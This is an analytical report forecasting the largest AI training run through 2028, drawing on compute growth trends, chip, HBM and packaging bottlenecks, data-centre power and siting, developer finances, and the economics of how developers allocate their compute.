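The record for training compute grew 4.6-fold a year on average from AlexNet to Astra. The average is 2.7-fold if the starting point is AlphaGo Zero and 3.6-fold if it is GPT-3. All three periods end at Astra, so the averages differ only because of the starting point.

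### Three extrapolations to the end of 2028

The choice of starting point matters more when a forecaster extrapolates the trend. Three growth rates are easy to defend: the long-run rate for notable models, the rate since GPT-4, and the rate since Grok 4, the previous record holder.

The last two need calculating. GPT-4 came out on 15 March 2023, three and a half years before Astra. Compute rose 45-fold in that time, or 3.0-fold a year. Using the earlier hardware-based figure of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, instead of Epoch AI's 2.1 × 10^25, would lower this to 2.8-fold. Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, about 14 months before Astra. Compute rose 1.9-fold between the two, or 1.7-fold a year. There are 2.3 years between mid-September 2026 and the end of 2028.

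| Growth rate | Yearly factor | Growth over 2.3 years | Record at end of 2028 (FLOP) | Million petaFLOP/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.3 | 29 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 310 |
| GPT-4 to Astra | 3.0 | 12.5 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 140 |
| Grok 4 to Astra | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 37 |

The highest forecast is more than eight times the lowest, although all three start from the same model and run for little more than two years.

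The growth rate since Grok 4 is the most recent but the least reliable, because errors in the compute estimates affect the rate more over a short period. Suppose Astra actually used 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 50% more than estimated. The yearly rate since Grok 4 would then be 2.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold, and the forecast for 2028 would more than triple, to about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP. The same error would raise the yearly rate since GPT-4 only from 3.0-fold to 3.3-fold.

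Forecasters who relied on short periods of data have made errors in both directions. Extending OpenAI's trend of tenfold yearly growth from AlphaGo Zero would have put the record at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP by May 2020, but GPT-3 used a two-hundredth of that. Lyzhov then found that compute had a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, and argued that growth had stalled. Extending GPT-3's compute at one doubling every two years would have given about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by March 2023, but GPT-4 used 26 times as much.

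The long-run rate has a different weakness. It describes notable models in general, and the record has lately fallen behind it. Applied again from GPT-3, Epoch AI's baseline of 4-fold to 5-fold growth gives a range of 3.5 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP for July 2025, which includes Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26. For September 2026 the range is 1.9 × 10^27 to 7.6 × 10^27, and Astra reached only half of the lower figure. That shortfall is a reason to prefer the rate since GPT-4, which covers four changes of record and is still fairly recent, though one model falling short doesn't prove that growth has slowed.

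### Why the record moves in jumps

A smooth curve also gets the timing wrong. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether any model will reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Astra's training compute is 6 per cent below that threshold. Growth of 4.3-fold a year would close the gap in about two weeks, and growth of 1.7-fold a year would close it in six, yet Astra was still the largest known model in early December 2026.

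Only a few developers can set a record, and each rarely starts a run that large. These runs often begin when a new cluster is ready. A developer's next flagship model also need not be larger than its last. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although each main GPT release up to GPT-4 was, as Transformer notes, roughly 100 times the size of the one before. Another step like that would have taken GPT-5 to 10^27 FLOP in 2025.

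Participants in the 2019 workshop estimated from OpenAI's chart that the record was broken about once a year. They also looked at five two-year periods between 2012 and 2018, and found that the record at least doubled in four of them, rose tenfold in three, and rose 32-fold in one or two. The periods overlap, so a single large jump counts more than once, and six years contain only three separate two-year periods.

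The table of record holders allows the same count for later years. Comparing the record at the end of each year from 2017 to 2025 gives seven overlapping two-year periods. The record did not change between the end of 2017 and the end of 2019, but it rose 58-fold between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023. It rose at least tenfold in three of the seven periods. Steady growth of 4.3-fold a year would have raised the record about 18-fold in every period. If growth in the two years after Astra falls within the historical range, the record in September 2028 will be between 9.4 × 10^26 and about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP.

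One commenter on the forecasting site in 2019 found a way to allow for the jumps. The record on any deadline belongs to a model announced some time earlier, so growth should run only to the expected date of the last record before the deadline. If n announcements fall at random over a period of length T, the last one comes, on average, at

T × n ÷ (n + 1)

The commenter counted about 15 noteworthy projects in seven years, or 2.7 in the remaining 15 months, and assumed that each would be larger than the one before. The last would then arrive after about 10.9 months, which allows just over three doublings at OpenAI's rate, compared with more than four on a smooth curve over the full 15 months. This correction for timing is sound, but the forecast was still far too high because the growth rate and the starting figure were both too high.

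The record rises in jumps, which makes a substantial difference to the forecasts for 2028. It has been broken seven times in the 6.3 years since GPT-3, which suggests about 2.6 more records in the next 2.3 years. On average, the last of them would come after 1.65 years, about eight months before the deadline. Counting growth only up to that point lowers the forecast from 2.7 × 10^28 to 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP at 4.3-fold annual growth, from 1.2 × 10^28 to 5.8 × 10^27 at 3.0-fold, and from 3.2 × 10^27 to 2.3 × 10^27 at 1.7-fold. A forecaster who ignores the jumps and starts from a newly set record will therefore tend to forecast too high.

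### When growth meets a limit

Even a well-measured trend does not show when it will end, as OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 about the growth in training compute. In a response published by AI Impacts that July, Ryan Carey argued that the pace could not last because training runs would cost billions of dollars within a few years.

A trend doesn't explain a slowdown afterwards, either. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that the largest models grew more slowly between 2016 and 2022 because of a chip shortage, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets or large models that companies had kept secret. Epoch AI later suggested that developers had been using far less compute than was available until about 2018, so they could grow quickly until they needed big dedicated clusters. These explanations have different implications for the next few years. Growth can recover when a chip shortage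 ends, but developers can't repeat the fast growth that came from catching up with the available hardware.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from the economics of hardware. They also call for monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in trends as well as extrapolate them.

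The trend must eventually break because the record has been growing faster than the supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the record grew 4.3-fold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of that supply would have to rise 1.7-fold a year, or 15-fold in five years. A run that started at 1 per cent of supply would need all of it after eight and a half years, and one that started at 5 per cent would do so after five and a half. Longer runs or better utilisation would postpone the date, and a developer unwilling to commit so many chips to one model would bring it forward, but a forecaster cannot get any of these quantities from the growth curve.

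## How much computing power can be supplied to one run?

An AI chip passes through several factories and then needs a building with enough electricity to run it. A shortage at any stage limits the largest training run, and the most limiting stage has changed more than once since 2024.

### From wafers to chips

TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, etches the logic circuits that do the arithmetic onto silicon wafers, each of which yields dozens of chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that supply the logic with data. Advanced packaging then joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring, mostly using TSMC's CoWoS process. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. A shortage of any component therefore reduces chip sales within a few months.

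Packaging was the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were taking nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output. TSMC responded by expanding from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. TrendForce, a research firm cited in TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, expects 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. It expects a shortfall of about 10 per cent by then, down from 20 per cent early in the year.

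Memory then became the bottleneck. By the second half of 2025, the same four companies were using nearly all the HBM in the world. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) explains that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and that the newest generation could need nearly four times as much. Manufacturers also have less reason to switch production to HBM, because ordinary memory has become so expensive that its margins are about the same.

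In October 2026 SK Hynix said that customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could ship. Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) reports that long-term contracts with 14 customers cover over half of the company's planned production for 2027 and 2028, and that demand still under negotiation would take the rest through 2029. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that the company expects the shortage to last through 2030. Customers who expect rationing may request more than they need, so the true gap could be smaller. But some have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, and Nvidia cut the memory bandwidth of its Rubin chips by 13 per cent so that more of the available memory would meet its requirements. They would have less reason to make these sacrifices if the shortage were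 mild.

Logic wafers were easier to get because phones and PCs use them too. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers took over 90 per cent of packaging and HBM but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic, so they could outbid other customers for more. Less of that capacity is now left to bid for, because the newest chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon all use TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Chiam and colleagues estimated in March 2026 that AI would take just under 60 per cent of the output of that process in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They considered logic the tightest constraint, followed by memory.

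They also calculated that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would be enough to make about 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates each chip at about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so redirecting those wafers would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, if enough memory were available for the chips.

TSMC said in October that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked whether customers would have the money, buildings and electricity to use the chips. It expects supply to be even tighter in 2027, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports. But according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, could not tell whether the gap between demand and supply would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

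Memory is probably a tighter limit than packaging or logic in late 2026. The packaging shortfall is small, and chip designers can still take some logic wafers from phone makers, but they already use almost all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Logic could become the tighter limit in 2027, though Epoch AI expects memory to remain the bottleneck through that year.

### How fast supply is growing

Newly sold computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI estimates for 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

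Google's chips show how uneven growth can be from one quarter to the next. Broadcom, which supplies most of them, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was double the previous quarter's computing power. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful because Google was moving to a newer design.

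Over longer periods, more chips and faster chips have contributed about equally to growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, so the systems' performance grew 2.5-fold a year. The split may differ for chip sales as a whole, which have grown at the same 2.5-fold rate.

Faster chips only partly relieve the shortages, because they tend to need more memory. Nvidia's move to Blackwell Ultra and Rubin raises the HBM on each chip by half, and Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to carry about four times as much as those chips. If the supply of HBM is fixed, fewer of these chips can be made, so each has to be much faster than its predecessor just to keep total computing power the same.

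Price-performance has improved by about 30 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Tech Jack Solutions quotes an Epoch AI figure of 37 per cent. The big cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Together, these trends account for annual growth of 2.2-fold to 2.3-fold (1.7 × 1.3 or 1.7 × 1.37), which is most of the 2.5-fold growth in chip supply.

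These figures describe the price of buying chips. Rental prices, by contrast, rose by about 30 per cent per GPU-hour in early 2026, so a budget that had paid for 100 hours then paid for about 77. Expensive memory could also slow the fall in purchase prices, because high-bandwidth memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025.

### The largest sites

A training run can use only installed chips, and usually only those in one place. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, from August 2024, when the Colossus 1 data centre opened in Memphis, to June 2026. The estimate is based on ten record-setting data points. When Epoch AI varied the data within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

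The table lists the five sites that Epoch AI ranked highest by computing power in late November 2026. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding electricity used for cooling.

| Site | Owner | IT power (GW) | Million H100-equivalents | Million H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1.25 | 1.48 | 1.18 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
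| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.21 |

New Carlisle has the second-largest power supply but only the third-most computing power, because its Amazon chips do less arithmetic per watt. A run can also use only part of a site's computing power. The GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, while the whole site had the equivalent of about 510,000 in May 2026 and has twice that now.

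In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several much larger ones would open within a few months of each other. The computing figures below come from that analysis, and the power figures come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which dates from November.

| Planned site | Expected | IT power (GW) | Million H100-equivalents |
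|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (for Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | – | 2.0 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | – | 3.5 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 1.63 | 3.7 |
| Stargate UAE (for OpenAI) | January 2028 | – | 2.0 |
| New Carlisle, expanded | March 2028 | 1.93 | 1.7 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | Second quarter of 2028 | 2.26 | – |
| Stargate New Mexico (for OpenAI) | 2028 | 1.75 | – |

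If Hyperion opens on time, the record will have grown 2.5-fold in the 13 months after late November 2026, or about 2.3-fold a year. That is well below the 3.3-fold trend and close to the growth in chip sales. Epoch AI reviewed the known projects and concluded that the record was unlikely to outpace the trend before the end of 2028. It also considers delays more likely than early openings.

### Electricity and building times

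A single site drawing a steady two gigawatts would use less than 2 per cent of the electricity that the world's data centres are projected to use in 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). That is an average of about 114 gigawatts.

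The difficulty is getting that much power to one place. Before a utility connects a large site, it must check that its lines and substations can carry the load, and it often has to build new ones. The IEA lists grid connection delays, power equipment shortages, chip packaging and memory among the limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support, and the IEA expects that some will never be built. Developers who build their own generators face the same equipment shortages.

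Local opposition to data centres is growing. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in nearly all of the local ballot measures on the subject, which numbered 41 across ten states by CNBC's count (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Measures that restrict new construction will mostly affect sites where work has not started, so they matter more for runs in 2029 and 2030 than in 2028.

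That delay is due to construction time. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A site that can host a run in mid-2028 is therefore probably already under construction and visible in satellite images. This makes the 2028 ceiling easier to estimate than most quantities in the forecast.

Epoch AI has also argued that longer lead times will slow scaling. To stay on the 3.3-fold annual growth trend with a one-year lead time, a company has to order a site 3.3 times the size of today's largest. With a two-year lead time, it has to order one 11 times the size, before it knows whether the models trained in the meantime will earn enough to pay for it. A cautious company will order a smaller site or wait for results, and either choice slows the trend even if chips and electricity are plentiful.

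So far, electrical power has grown more slowly than computing power. The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year, while computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year. The computing power that each watt supports has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year.

### What one gigawatt provides

A gigawatt can power around a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. To see what that means for training, suppose a developer's site has a total supply of one gigawatt.

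Part of a site's power goes to cooling and other overheads. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks together have 20.4 gigawatts of total capacity and 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, a ratio of 1.3, so each gigawatt of total capacity leaves about 770 megawatts for computing.

Abilene shows how many chips that can run. If all its chips are Blackwell GPUs like those used for Astra, each worth 2.5 H100s, its 1.02 million H100-equivalents are about 408,000 GPUs. Its IT power of 824 megawatts then comes to about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including the servers and networking around it. At that rate 770 megawatts will run about 380,000 GPUs. With the same 16-bit speed and 40 per cent utilisation that reproduced Astra's total, a run of 100 days gives:

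380,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400 s) ≈ 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP

This is 38 million petaFLOP/s-days, about 3.5 times Astra's estimated compute. The same gigawatt would support about a third fewer H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's efficiency, and nearly twice as many at the efficiency planned for Hyperion (2.3 million per gigawatt of IT power).

Data centres typically draw 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A site must still be able to run all its chips at once, so the lower average does not reduce the number of chips. Lowering the result by another 30 per cent would count some of the idle time twice, because the utilisation figure already allows for chips that are waiting.

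Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle cost $35 billion when it had about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity, or roughly $32 billion per gigawatt.

### Why the largest site cannot outgrow supply for ever

Like the largest run, the largest site has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Its computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year and the world's stock 2.5-fold, so its share of that stock rises 1.3-fold a year. The largest site in March 2026 was New Carlisle, with about 690,000 H100-equivalents. That was 3.4 per cent of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI assumes were all running by then. At these rates the largest site would hold about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power in early 2030.

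Ten per cent is a large share for one developer to supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If its share were the same in 2030, it would have to put most or all of its chips into a single site to keep up with the trend. Developers can delay the problem by increasing their share. In Epoch AI's illustration, the top two developers start with 20 per cent between them, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples each year. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

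AI is also taking a larger share of chip factories' output. When its share of 3-nanometre wafers rises from 60 to 86 per cent, AI chip designers get 1.4 times as many wafers, even if TSMC makes no more than before. Taking all the remaining wafers would increase their supply by only another 16 per cent.

### Will supply be the limit before 2030?

Chip manufacturing may limit growth in computing power, because TSMC has expanded slowly in the past. It told investors in October that its total capacity had historically grown by between 4 and 9 per cent a year. Output of a new process can grow much faster, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC shipped 1.8 times as many 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 as in 2024. But part of AI's growth has come from displacing other customers, and few will be left to displace by 2028. According to a forum post on SemiWiki, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis,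 expects the next bottleneck to be the machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Market forecasts also imply growth well below the recent trend. TechInsights' *Narrative* (2026) predicts that the number of AI processors sold will grow by 18 per cent a year to 2030. If chips kept getting 1.6 times faster each year, the computing power sold would grow only 1.9-fold a year.

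Electricity supply is a further reason for doubt. About 13 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would raise annual sales to about 200 million in 2028. Even at Hyperion's planned efficiency, those chips would need nearly 90 gigawatts of IT power. They would draw about 80 gigawatts on average, including overheads, if they ran at 70 per cent of capacity. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), so the IEA's projection implies that their average demand will rise by 59 gigawatts by 2030. AI accounts for about three quarters of that rise, or 44 gigawatts. The chips sold in 2028 alone would thus need nearly twice the extra electricity that the IEA expects AI to use over five years. Either chip sales will grow more slowly than 2.5-fold a year or the IEA's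 projection is much too low.

But manufacturers have removed bottlenecks quickly when customers were willing to pay. If TrendForce is right, TSMC will have more than tripled its packaging capacity in two years. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC has also brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027 and is adding another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan, due to start production in the first half of 2028. Wei expects output of the newer 2-nanometre process to double in 2027.

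Large orders already support this expansion. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* reports that Anthropic wants 5 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips next year and another 10 the year after. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to enable more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. These are only plans, and the chips still need memory, but they make money less likely to be the first limit on construction.

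The evidence favours a slowdown in total supply before 2030, mainly because of electricity and memory, but this would have a limited effect on the record in 2028. If supply grows 2.5-fold a year, total sales will reach about 130 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and Hyperion's 3.7 million would be under 3 per cent of that. At the slower rate of 1.9-fold, Hyperion's share would be 4 per cent. Either way, there would be enough chips for one such site, so the limit on the run is how much computing power a developer can assemble and supply with electricity in one place.

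### The ceiling for one run in 2028

Hyperion is the largest site in the 2028 plans for which Epoch AI's June analysis gave a computing figure. With each H100 counted at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the same utilisation and the same 100 days, it could supply:

3.7 million × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

A reasonable central estimate is 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, which is about 150 million petaFLOP/s-days, or 14 times Astra's compute. The estimate depends heavily on numerical precision, because Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed. A run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would reach about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP. A run entirely in 16-bit arithmetic would reach only 5.8 × 10^27 FLOP if the chips are Nvidia's Rubins, which are 4.4 times faster at 8 bits than at 16, according to Vladimir Nesov's figures. Real runs mix the two, so the central estimate lies between these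 totals.

Delays could lower this ceiling, but if Hyperion opened six months late, a 100-day run could still finish by October 2028, in time for an announcement that year. If every site larger than Colossus 2 opened a year late, the ceiling would be close to what Colossus 2 can already supply, about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Fairwater Wisconsin could raise the ceiling. If its chips were as efficient as Hyperion's, it could hold about 5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, but it would have to open on schedule in the second quarter.

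A run spread over several sites could exceed all of these figures. For a single site, the central estimate of the ceiling is 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, less than half the 2.7 × 10^28 that a smooth 4.3-fold trend gives for the end of 2028. To reach that total, a developer would need to train almost entirely at 8 bits, run for about 200 days, or link more than one site.

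## How much will developers spend, and what share goes to one run?

A 100-day run using all of Hyperion, the site behind the central estimate for 2028, would cost about $6.4 billion. This figure assumes that a run like GPT-6 Astra's gets 1.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, and adds two years of 30 per cent improvement in price-performance. On the same assumptions, Astra cost about $0.8 billion. A developer will pay eight times as much only if it can raise the money and has no better use for the chips.

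### Revenue, cash and debt

*An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year and $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. The sum is rough because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

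Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year.

Developers spend much of this revenue on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

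Neither rate can last long. Two more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion. That is nearly as much as the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies together expected to invest in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough for more than three years of compute at the current rate. In November it offered 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Its commitments are far larger. Nolan puts the total at $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic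 plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a lower figure. By any of these counts, most of the money must come from future revenue or from lenders.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. A company set up for the purpose can borrow $34.5 billion of this to buy racks of Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the debt.

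Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on the largest portion of the Broadcom-backed debt and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't back. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that gap, because the backed lenders also get their money first. Another $15.2 billion of debt pays for five data centres, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. It is even less likely to limit a single run, since the $6.4 billion for a Hyperion-sized run is about 4 per cent of what Anthropic had available in September. Financing for the whole industry is less secure. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, five large technology companies were on course to be spending more on capital projects by the end of 2026 than their businesses generate in cash, after which they would have to borrow more or use their savings.

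### How much of the world's compute is left to take?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimates for the three add up to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. The percentage depends on how long chips take to go from sale to use. A lag of three months implies that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, which gives 22 per cent. A lag of six months implies 12 million, which gives 30 per cent.

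Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken most of the supply, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require global investment in AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. For a run in 2028, the developers can probably still take a larger share of the supply.

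### What single runs have cost

Developers rarely publish the cost of a run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which held the compute record in July 2025, cost around $500 million. For GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, it uses a round figure of $200 million for pretraining but expects the true cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's. Even past costs are therefore uncertain by a factor of two. Astra has since used nearly twice as much compute as Grok 4.

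Dividing the growth in compute by the improvement in price-performance gives an estimate of the growth in cost. Record training compute has grown 3.0-fold a year since GPT-4, and each year a dollar has bought about 1.3 times as much compute as the year before, so the cost of the largest run has grown about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a cost of $0.8 billion for Astra implies about $44 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Projecting forwards from Grok 4 gives about $690 million for Astra, reasonably close to the $0.8 billion calculated from GPU-hours. A developer that rented its chips at the higher prices of 2026 would have paid more.

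Total budgets have grown faster than the cost of the largest run. If OpenAI's compute spending triples each year while the cost of the largest run grows 2.3-fold, the run's share of spending falls by about a quarter a year. Astra's estimated cost is 1.6 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

### When is a larger run worth its cost?

Chips that are training a model cannot serve customers or run experiments at the same time. A larger run is therefore worthwhile only if the better model earns more than the chips would in their best other use. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the choice to the publication Transformer as a trade-off between pretraining, later training and inference.

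A simple model makes the condition precise. Let C be the compute in the run, V(C) the value of the resulting model over its lifetime, and p the value of one operation in its best other use. The developer gains V(C) − pC, which is largest when one more operation adds exactly p to the value of the model. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same value, v. Then V(C) = v × log₁₀ C plus a constant, and the best run satisfies:

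v ÷ (C × ln 10) = p, so pC = v ÷ 2.3 ≈ 0.43v

The developer should spend 43 per cent of the value that a tenfold larger run would add. If OpenAI followed this rule and Astra cost $0.8 billion, a tenfold larger run would have added about $1.8 billion in value. OpenAI's revenue is above $40 billion a year, so it takes in that much in less than three weeks. Either OpenAI expected little extra value from a larger run, or something other than cost prevented one.

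The rental price of scarce chips understates what they can earn. Reported projections compiled by Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, a 60/40 split. If the split was the same in the third quarter of 2026, about $4 billion of inference spending supported $17 billion of revenue, or more than $4 per dollar. At that rate, the chips that trained Astra could have earned about $3.4 billion by serving customers instead. This estimate is probably too high, because a company serves its most profitable customers first and has other costs to cover. But it suggests that the true cost of a run can be several times the bill for the chips.

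xAI, now part of SpaceX, recently faced this choice with Colossus 1, a former record-setting cluster. It agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A 100-day run on Colossus 1 at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than Astra. Over 100 days, the full agreement pays up to $4.1 billion, partly for the Colossus 2 capacity. The company chose the rent, but kept most of the planned capacity of Colossus 2, its newer and larger site, available for other uses.

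### Does the best model take the market?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, saw the fast growth in compute up to 2018 as a sign of low returns. If each improvement takes many times more compute than the last, spending can rise quickly because progress is expensive, even if compute has not become more valuable. That growth stops when the next improvement would cost more than it earns.

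A small improvement in performance can still bring in a lot of money when customers choose the best model. Suppose a run ten times larger makes a model only slightly better, but that moves a tenth of a $100 billion-a-year market to its developer for six months. The developer would gain $5 billion in revenue, nearly three times the $1.8 billion implied by Astra's cost. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said that even consumers switch at once when a new version of its Opus model comes out, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

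The same competition can push developers to spend more than they gain. If two rivals each train a model ten times larger, neither may win customers from the other, but each would have lost customers if it alone had held back. Price competition weakens this incentive by lowering what the winner earns. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million.

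Sales figures suggest that customers pay for better models, but the best model need not be the largest. Anthropic reached its current revenue with models that mostly took no more than 10^26 FLOP each to train. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to improve their models, but a much weaker one to set a compute record until cheaper ways to improve them run out.

### How developers divide their chips

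According to press reports, OpenAI's 2024 accounts include $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute. The charge covers only part of the cost of the research chips, because companies spread that cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the charge to $2 billion, which brings the total for research and development compute to about $5 billion.

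Epoch AI found that most of that money paid for research and experiments, not final runs. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to $500 million, it would have taken 4 to 10 per cent of the total. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

Developers use so much of their compute on experiments because experiments reduce the risk of a large run. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before committing to a large run. A flawed method can waste months of the whole cluster's time in a large run, but only a few days on a few chips in a small experiment.

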